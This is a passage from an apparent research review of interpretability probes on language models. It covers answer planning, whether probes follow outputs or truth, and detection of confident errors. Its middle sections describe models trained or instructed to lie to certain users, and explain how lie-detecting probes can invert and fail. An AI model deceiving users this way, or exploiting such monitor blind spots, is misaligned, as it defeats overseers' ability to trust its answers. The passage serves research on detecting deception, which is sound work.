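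Comparing different responses to the same question avoids many of these problems, because the wording, the order of the options and the difficulty stay the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Once the difficulty of each question was known, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Researchers could test an answer probe in a similar way on questions where random sampling leads the model to different answers.

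### Information stored for later and information useful now

An answer may be readable early even if the model hasn't planned it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why hidden states might predict later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the next token that also happens to help later. For example, a model may need its preference for option C in order to write "C looks more likely", and the same information predicts its final answer.

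Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens couldn't shape earlier hidden states. For a model the size of GPT-2, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens scored 5.33. So most of the benefit of earlier states didn't require the model to prepare for later tokens. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

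Later work supports parts of both accounts. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that myopic training hurt performance much more in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 3.29 compared with 2.53 without it. They also removed features from a trained model, Gemma 2, one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to a linear predictor of upcoming words. So models do store information for later, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason a linear predictor works a few tokens ahead.

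In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict the length of the response, the animal in a story or the answer to a multiple-choice question. They took the probes' success as evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a model's output can be predictable far ahead without any planning, as when it writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

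They repeated the animal experiment, but this time replaced the states of the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story then featured that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the models could have worked out the original choice again from the earlier tokens. But the result shows that the readable state at the last token usually didn't determine which animal appeared.

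Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it causes a later word and makes the model prepare for that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar definition. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". In Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found internal features for the coming noun, and strengthening these features made a correct "an" more likely. In rhyming couplets, where the model would have to plan further ahead, changing the rhyme features changed the final word, but the words before it didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme.

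Other work on rhymes shows that a model's state can contain readable information that the model barely uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more favourable to planning, and reports that steering 23 models towards a particular noun also changed the article they wrote before it.

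How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before an output related mainly to the next few tokens in grammar-like text, but carried information about much later tokens in path-finding tasks.

A probe can recover an answer preference (δ) whether the model stored it for the verdict or was using it to write the current sentence, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the preference is a plan. Only an intervention can show that the model uses an early decision to reach its later verdict.

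### Checks for an answer probe

1. Keep all responses to a question on the same side of the train-test split.
2. At the same positions, train a second probe for the next candidate the model will name. Compare the two where their targets differ, each against its own chance level.
3. Retrain the probe on shuffled labels and use that score as the baseline if it exceeds theoretical chance.
4. Give the same text to simpler predictors, such as the last option mentioned, the position in the response and a language model that reads the reasoning.
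5. Before interpreting a low score, confirm that the probe learned its training examples and can find a planted signal.
6. Report results separately for questions the model gets wrong.

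## When the model is wrong: does the readout follow the output or the truth?

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions right, a probe that only repeats the model's answers will also be right 90% of the time. We can distinguish it from a probe that follows the truth only on the 100 questions the model gets wrong.

### What 100 errors can show

Overall accuracy can hide the difference even when it is above 90%. These two invented probes both score 92% against the truth:

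| | Correct where the model was right (900) | Correct where the model was wrong (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Probe B | 840 | 80 | 920 |

Probe A mostly follows the output, since it gives the model's wrong answer on 70 of the 100 errors. Probe B mostly follows the truth, but it is less accurate where the model was right. Someone who flagged every question on which the probe and the model disagree would catch 30 errors with 10 false alarms using probe A, and 80 errors with 60 false alarms using probe B.

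When a model gets a two-option question wrong, the other option must be right, so a probe's answer always matches either the model's output or the truth. A probe that is right on 25% of these errors therefore gives the model's answer on the other 75%. With four options, the probe can also pick a wrong answer that the model didn't give. If it is right on 25% of the errors, it may give the model's answer on anywhere from 0% to 75% of them. Random guessing would match the output on 25% of the errors and the truth on another 25%. Four-option questions can therefore show that a probe follows neither the output nor the truth, whereas on two-option questions such a probe would match each around 50% of the time.

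The probe's rate of agreement with the output on errors also needs its own baseline. If a model answers "yes" too often, perhaps 80 of its 100 errors are wrong "yes" answers. A probe that always outputs "yes" would then match the output on 80% of the errors without tracking either the output or the truth.

### Two sets of naturally wrong answers

The comparison task was the only one of Zhang and colleagues' main conditions in which the model made mistakes. It got 10 of the 64 questions wrong, and in eight of those runs δ settled on the wrong answer before the verdict. The final margin in this table is the size of δ at the last token before the verdict:

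| Runs | Number | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean final margin | Mean sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, committed | 54 | 32.9 | 36 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, committed | 8 | 18.6 | 14 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Wrong, not committed | 2 | – | – | 0.9 | 9.0 |

The definition of commitment guarantees a match with the eventual answer, but not a large margin. A margin of 6.2 gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.8%, so most of these errors weren't near ties. A readout that tracked the truth would have had the opposite sign throughout the lead.

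Ten runs can't support a much stronger conclusion, because eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The wrong runs had shorter leads, smaller margins and more sign changes, but these are averages over eight runs, and the questions may have been harder ones with two nearly equal sums. The model may also have made a mistake in its written working and δ may then have followed the text. The stricter replication added no cases because the model answered every question correctly.

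These errors are also evidence about δ itself, not about the probes that recover it. The layer-21 readouts with correlations of around 0.95 were for parity questions, all of which the model answered correctly. But in the replication, δ favoured the wrong answer at about a third of the parity states that Zhang and colleagues rescored, because the model hadn't settled on an answer yet. A readout's accuracy at states like these would show whether it follows the preference or the truth, which a correlation over all states doesn't.

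Han and colleagues had more errors to analyze, and their questions had four options. They trained an attention probe to predict Qwen3-8B's final answer, using the letters the model chose, right or wrong, as labels. On the 102 test questions that the model answered incorrectly, the probe output the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. It therefore follows the output, though somewhat less closely than across all the questions, where it matched the model about 90% of the time.

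The probe's misses were more often the correct letter than either of the other two. The correct letter came up 11.5% of the time and the other two about 4% each, whereas an even spread would have given each of the three 6.7%. The probe may have picked up some information about the right answer. But the right answer is also likely to be the model's second choice, which a probe for the model's preference would sometimes output. Han and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing their main results, and they didn't train a matching probe on the correct letters.

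*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 candidate answers. On trials where the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe trained on the last layer to predict the correct answer found it 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The correct answer was therefore still available in the layer that produces the output. Since the correct answer and the model's wrong answer can both be present at once, as they were in Sun and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the training labels largely determine which one a probe finds.

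### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Natural errors are scarce and tend to occur on unusually hard questions. Researchers can avoid both problems by making a model answer wrongly in marked contexts.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. They could then train a probe on the normal prompts, where the model's answers are right, and test it on the Bob prompts, where its answers are wrong in a known way.

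The correct answer and the model's output agree on the normal prompts, so training on them doesn't determine which of the two a probe will follow. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model was about to write something else, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the output. The best method used hidden states from two versions of each question, one completed with each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used for training.

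*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied the same ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag being set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

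On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same number. A researcher who trains one probe on the true bits and another on the prescribed answers, using only ally trials, is running the same calculation twice and gets the same weights. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the labels turns every correctly ranked pair of trials into an incorrectly ranked one, so for a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

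$$\text{AUROC}(\text{prescribed answer}) = 1 - \text{AUROC}(\text{truth})$$

A score of 0.1 as a truth detector is therefore also a score of 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". A researcher who overlooks it could easily conclude from the 0.1 that the model has learned to hide the truth.

The main test used Gemma-2-9B. Jayabahu trained it with rewards for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied to rivals on every trial. The table gives results for this model and several others, all from probes on the last layer, tested on rival trials:

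| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, trained on allies only | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

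In the first three rows, the probe trained on ally trials ranks rival trials almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained the same way on earlier layers of these models ranked rival trials perfectly, so the reversal happens in the later layers, as it sometimes did in the Bob experiments. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth in every model, and from layer 4 onwards in the reward-trained Gemma model.

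That probe can't have worked by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. Getting the truth from those two requires keeping the prescribed answer for allies and reversing it for rivals, which no weighted sum of the two can do. The probe must have used something closer to the bit itself. Training on both kinds of trial also used about twice as many examples, so the comparison shows that the truth was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

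The last two rows are an exception. These models never learned the game and gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. The probes trained on allies then mostly followed the truth. If they had been reading the model's actual output, their AUROC should have been around 0.5, because a constant answer has no relation to the bit. These models may not have computed the prescribed answer for rivals at all, which would have left the bit as the main thing for the probes to pick up. In the models that lied reliably, the prescribed and actual answers were almost always the same, so the experiment can't distinguish which of them the reversed probes followed.

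A more serious worry is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe might just read a copy that the model has carried forward. Jayabahu therefore also ran a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both roles was at chance through layer 16 and perfect by layer 24, which suggests that it was reading a computed result. However, in a repeat of this experiment the model lied to rivals on only about 55% of trials, and no model that had to infer the bit learned to deceive reliably. Recovering the bit also does not show that the model uses it, and steering along the recovered direction made the reward-trained Gemma model truthful on at most 2 of 1,000 trials.

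### Why late layers favour the output

A hidden state with only two coordinates is enough to reproduce the reversal. Let $t$ be the true answer and $o$ the model's output, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the state be

$$h = (a\,t,\; b\,o)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths with which the state encodes each. On honest examples $t = o$, so every training state is either $(a, b)$ or $(-a, -b)$. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights will then have weights proportional to $(a, b)$, because any other direction needs larger weights for the same result. Scaled to give exactly +1 or −1 on the honest examples, its output on an example where the model gives the wrong answer, so that $o = -t$, is

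$$\hat{y} = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}\; t$$

If the state encodes the truth three times as strongly as the output, the readout equals $0.8\,t$ and the probe gives the correct answer. If the state encodes the output three times as strongly as the truth, the readout equals $-0.8\,t$ and the probe gives the model's wrong answer. Both probes are perfect on honest examples. Once the training data include examples where the truth and the output disagree, the only weights that fit every example are $(1/a,\, 0)$, which ignore the output. These weights recover the truth however small $a$ is, as long as it isn't zero and there is no noise.

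The two-coordinate model explains why the layer matters. At the answer position, the last hidden state has to produce the output, so it must encode the output strongly. A middle layer may already represent the relevant fact before later layers turn it into a reply. The two-coordinate model also fits another of Jayabahu's results. For four reward-trained models, the directions learned from allies and from both roles had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 in the last layer. In the two-coordinate model, that cosine is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and the probe reverses whenever it is below about 0.71. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates and needn't keep the two answers at right angles, so this agreement is only suggestive.

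Testing a probe on new honest examples can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a new probe on ally trials for each. The truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Most of this variation came from refitting the probe, not from the model reversing its representation of the truth, because a single probe trained under a reference instruction and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 wordings. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A fixed probe isn't always better, though. When Jayabahu applied probes from the stated-bit game to the queue version, some scored well below chance, while newly trained ones worked.

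We also can't tell whether a probe tracks the output or the truth if it is trained and tested only on cases where the two are opposites. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*) asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged 97% of simple affirmative statements under the truthful and neutral instructions, and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14. But the team trained separate probes for each condition. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is the reverse of the truth, so a probe for the truth with its sign flipped would score just as well. The result is therefore compatible with the model encoding the output,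 the truth, or both. Testing one fixed probe across all three instructions would help distinguish these possibilities.

More varied training is the usual remedy, and it worked for the truth probes of Ying and colleagues. One of their tests prompts the model to play a dishonest person, which makes false statements the expected ones. Probes trained on a single kind of truth did poorly on this test, probably for the same reason as in the game. If true statements are always the expected ones during training, a probe can learn to detect either truth or expectedness.

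### Conflicting documents

An output can depart from a source document as well as from the correct answer. When a chatbot searches for information, it may retrieve two documents that contradict each other and take its answer from one of them. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models pairs of documents like this. For example, one might date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989.

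Assefa and Cho grouped the hidden states by the document from which the model took its answer and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. For Qwen3.5-0.8B at layer 13, the probe's AUROC on new questions was 0.994. The dataset normally puts the true answer in the first document, so a probe for the chosen document could also be detecting whether the model had chosen the truth. They therefore ran the questions again with the documents swapped. The AUROC was 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 in the swapped one. They found that the probe's sign followed the document the model answered from, not the document with the true answer. A direction for the truth would have reversed in one of the two orders. Results were similar in Gemma 3 1B, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.985.

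These near-perfect scores come from the tokens where the model gives its answer. In Qwen, the readout was much weaker at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe may mostly detect the words being written, as in Han and colleagues' synthetic task. The experiment is good evidence about which label the direction follows, but weaker evidence that the model chooses its answer early. Both models are very small, and all the conflicts have the same format.

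### What happens when the user replies

The studies so far applied each probe to a single answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a linear probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, labeled by whether they were correct. It then applied the same probe, without retraining, to the model's second answer, given after the user had asked again, agreed, supplied the correct answer or argued for a wrong one. The probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be correct.

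| What happened to the answer | What a truth probe should do | Average change, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed wrong when the user asked again | stay the same | +0.38 |
| Changed from wrong to correct when the user supplied the answer | rise | +0.64 |
| Changed from correct to wrong when the user argued for a wrong answer | fall | −0.35 |

The last two rows are what one would expect from a truth probe, but the first row counts against it. In 67 of the 81 cases, the model repeated its wrong answer exactly, and the score rose by 0.40 on average even though the answer was still wrong. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is true.

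The probe's close fit to its training questions may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Wrong first answers to those questions start with very low scores, so almost any change in the hidden state will raise them. However, the rise was still 0.32 on questions the probe hadn't been trained on. Also, if asking again only added noise, correct first answers should have lost some of their high scores. The average change over all 200 questions was +0.15, and the 81 persistent errors account for practically all of it, so the scores of the other answers hardly changed on average.

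The effect doesn't hold for all language models. On new questions, Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20 when the user asked again. The change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B and negative in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Tran calls the readout a "persistence" signal only to describe the pattern, and doesn't claim that it causes the model to keep its answer.

After users argued for a wrong answer, the fixed probe's AUROC against correctness on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". That probability had an AUROC of 0.852 before the users' replies and 0.862 after them, so the model's computation could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

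The training contexts explain this too. Correct first answers are probably more likely to be ones the model would stand by, since models tend to be surer of things they get right. A probe trained on first answers could learn to detect either property, and the two no longer coincided later in the conversation. Tran also averaged the last layer's hidden states over the answer tokens, a layer and position that both favour information about the output. But other layers and tokens gave a rise too, at least on the questions used for training, so it isn't clear that moving the probe would fix this.

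### Instructed lies and honest mistakes

Probes recover the truth most clearly in experiments where the model has to use it to answer wrongly. A model can't reliably give a rival the opposite of the bit without using the bit. In the Bob experiments, fine-tuning left the models able to answer correctly when the name was missing. It isn't surprising that a probe could find the right answer in both cases.

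Ordinary mistakes may differ from lies. If a model never learned who directed a film, it has no correct answer for a probe to find, so a high score on lies doesn't show that the probe would catch this kind of error. Dropping a carry in a sum falls between the two cases, because the model has all the numbers it needs but may never compute the right total.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to label than deception. Training a probe on both honest and deceptive contexts requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that hasn't been caught lying. On questions with known answers, anyone can label the model's mistakes and train a probe on them directly. These probes still need checking, since Lu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that such probes often score a wrong answer the model endorses above a correct one it rejects.

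## Probes trained on correctness: do they know more than the output?

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether each of the model's answers is right. These probes often detect errors, which suggests that hidden states contain information about correctness that the answer lacks. But an observer can also check an answer without a probe, by looking at the probability the model gave it, asking the model whether it is true, or running the question again to see whether the answer changes. A probe reveals information beyond the output only if it detects errors better than these checks do.

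In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a direction in a model's hidden states that answered questions slightly more accurately than the model did. They used no truth labels, only the requirement that a claim and its negation get opposite scores. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes can separate short true statements from false ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why probes are more accurate than model outputs. On three sets of questions, probes on the model GPT-J were right 62.5%, 88.6% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.8%, 84.1% and 50.4% for the model's own choices. On the first two sets, however, the probe and the model rarely disagreed when both were confident. The team attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, whereas the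 model was often far too confident. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, unlike the model. When the team fine-tuned a similar model, GPT2-XL, on correct answers, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets.

### Confidently wrong answers

Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a probe can predict correctness well just by detecting the model's uncertainty. To find out whether it detects anything else, researchers can test it only on answers that the model gives confidently. Those answers show few of the usual signs of uncertainty, so the probe needs other information to find the errors.

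Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this test on FinQA, whose questions require short calculations from company filings. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then had them answer each question eight more times, and called the original answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

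The main probe used the average hidden state over the whole response, two thirds of the way through the network. A second probe used only the last token of the prompt. Wang compared them with the probabilities of the response's tokens and with the probability of "True" when the model had to check its own answer. A separate classifier, trained on the same labels as the probes, combined all these output signals. The table shows the AUROC on confident answers:

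| Model | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the response | Probe on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probes beat the output signals in all three models, and the trained combination rules out access to labels as the only reason. If reviewers could check only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would find 40% of the model's confident errors using the main probe's ranking, compared with 23% using the model's own True/False check.

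It is less clear what the probes detect. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625. An untrained network has learned nothing about finance, so this score must come from surface features of the text. The pilot included unconfident answers, so its score isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Wang didn't test a classifier that uses only the text of the question and the response, but the pilot suggests that one could match part of the probes' performance.

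Most of the probes' advantage also appears before the model writes anything, so they may have learned which kinds of question the model confidently gets wrong. The types of error fit this explanation. The main probe's advantage was largest where the model had the right numbers but miscalculated, and where its answer had the wrong sign. Both mistakes could easily depend on how a question is phrased.

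Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, made a similar comparison for 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether claims were true. For each model, the researchers kept the half of the claims where its probability of "Yes" was furthest from 50%. They then calculated how far the AUROC of a last-layer probe exceeded that of the model's own probability. These are the medians across models for two kinds of linear probe:

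| Claims | Confident judgements that were wrong | Difference-of-means probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (answers to misleading questions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (whether a film review is positive) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

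The researchers conclude that probes are worth using where models are often confidently wrong, because elsewhere the output is already a good guide. TruthfulQA fits this explanation, but RTE has the second-highest share of confident errors and one of the smallest gains from probing. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so their share can't fully explain the gains.

The gains also varied widely between models. Llama-405B gained at most 0.06 on any of the five datasets, while Qwen3-27B gained between 0.25 and 0.42. All the models received plain text without the formatting that chat models normally get, which may have made some models' probabilities less reliable. Some of the largest gains could therefore come from a weak baseline.

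### Facts that a model never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model can recognize but doesn't state. They asked three models about 1,700 questions with one correct answer, such as who wrote a certain book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. A scoring method $S$ then gets credit for each pair in which it ranks a correct answer $a$ above a wrong one $\tilde{a}$:

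$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and Ω is the set of all such pairs. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a fact to the extent that a score computed from its hidden states gets a higher $K$ than every score computed from its output.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores of six candidates:

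| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best output score's, averaged over all models and question types. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, mainly because Llama was good at checking answers when asked. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

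A perfect ranking is a weaker result than it sounds, because $K$ does not account for the size of the scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so it rated even the best candidate slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The form of the answers may also have helped the probe rank them. The correct answers that the team added came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model's samples. The probe may have learned to favour tidy names in training, because its correct examples were the model's most probable answers and its wrong examples came from more random sampling.

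The experiment also doesn't show that the correct answer was in the hidden states while the model was answering. The probe used a state that the model computed after receiving both the question and a candidate answer. A model may be able to connect "Volvo B58" with "Volvo Buses" when given both, yet never retrieve the second from the first. A probe given only the question could then find nothing. The accuracy gains reflect this difference between recognizing an answer and retrieving it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the team added the correct answers missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

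### When the scores contain more than the answer

A model's output scores (logits) can reveal the correct answer even when the answer it writes is wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two options, A and B, each correct half the time. The model always gives A a logit of 0. It gives B a logit of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't, so it always answers A. A probe that recovers the correct option from the hidden state will be right on every one of the model's errors, but so will anyone who checks whether B's logit is −1 or −2. The probe therefore hasn't found anything that the output scores lack.

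The model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so they can contain less information about the correct answer than that state does, but not more. To test whether they contain less, researchers can train one decoder on the final state and another on the logits, then compare the two on the same model errors.

Ravulapalli and Chadha did so with Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt assigned tasks to six entities, added distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. At a late checkpoint, they detected no advantage for the hidden state over the logits on the 193 prompts the model got wrong. The difference in log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.007 in favour of the logits, with a 95% interval of about ±0.17.

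This is weak evidence that the logits had kept everything, because both decoders performed near chance. The final-state decoder was right on 14% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18%, while guessing among the six listed tasks would be right 17% of the time. In a separate set of trials at the same checkpoint, a probe on a selected layer identified the correct task on 225 of 272 errors. So some layer contained the answer, but the comparison was too weak to show whether the information reached the final state or the logits.

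The A and B example also applies to the larger studies. Wang reduced the output to four numbers per response, and Gekhman and colleagues scored each candidate with one number at a time. A decoder with access to all the logits might have done better in both cases.

### How much of the signal is question difficulty?

Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a probe can predict errors by recognizing them. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how far a probe can get from the question alone. They built a difference-of-means probe from hidden states at the end of each prompt, like the one Cox and colleagues used, but labelled the questions by whether the model got them right. They found its direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then applied it to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings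 of the question text from a separate model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

| Questions | Direction in hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
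| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text embeddings predicted success better than the hidden states for five of the six models. The hidden states did better when the subject changed, which suggests that they contain more general information than which topics are hard. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction partly as confidence, because questions a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores.

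The direction learned from trivia worked well on simple arithmetic but failed on word problems. The hidden states still contain information about success on word problems, since directions found on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well.

If a probe mainly detects how difficult a question is, a different model's hidden states should also predict whether the first model will answer correctly. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's states generally did about as well. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

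The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states now gave slightly better predictions. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the published differences imply an average AUROC across layers of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative, compared with 0.75 and 0.73 on the full set. The selection also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage, because any signal of that model's own success is misleading when only one model is right. The result is still evidence of some model-specific information about facts, since without it neither model's states should have an advantage. On mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage even here.

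Difficulty also matters in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which compares predictions across questions and between responses to the same question. The model runs its layers four times for each token. The correctness probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, and the test included only responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. On 1,164 of the harder questions, adding the hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval that just included zero. The method of combining the predictors also changed, so difficulty may not account for the whole drop.

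When one response to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The baseline did so in 52%, so difficulty can't explain the probe's success. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Both seem to detect responses that are about to rush to an answer. In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored the right response higher 76% of the time when the wrong response stated its answer sooner, and 52% of the time otherwise. The result also didn't clearly recur on GSM8K (53% of pairs) or in a second version of the model (57%).

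### The model's own judgement of truth

A probe trained on correctness might also detect whether the model is currently treating its answer as true. This differs from the truth because the model can be mistaken, and from the answer itself because the model can write an answer and then take it back.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tests whether models retract wrong answers that they contradict when asked separately. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", but correctly say in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind and let the model continue writing after each one to see whether it would correct itself. It usually didn't. On questions like the one above, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of these answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%.

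Yang and Jia trained linear probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on three unrelated sets of questions, then applied them to the hidden state at the end of each answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether these answers were correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. Low scores were associated with retraction, while wrong answers that the model did not retract tended to score high. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure the model's momentary belief about its answer, which can conflict with facts it gives when asked separately. Tran similarly found that a probe's score could rise when a model repeated a wrong answer.

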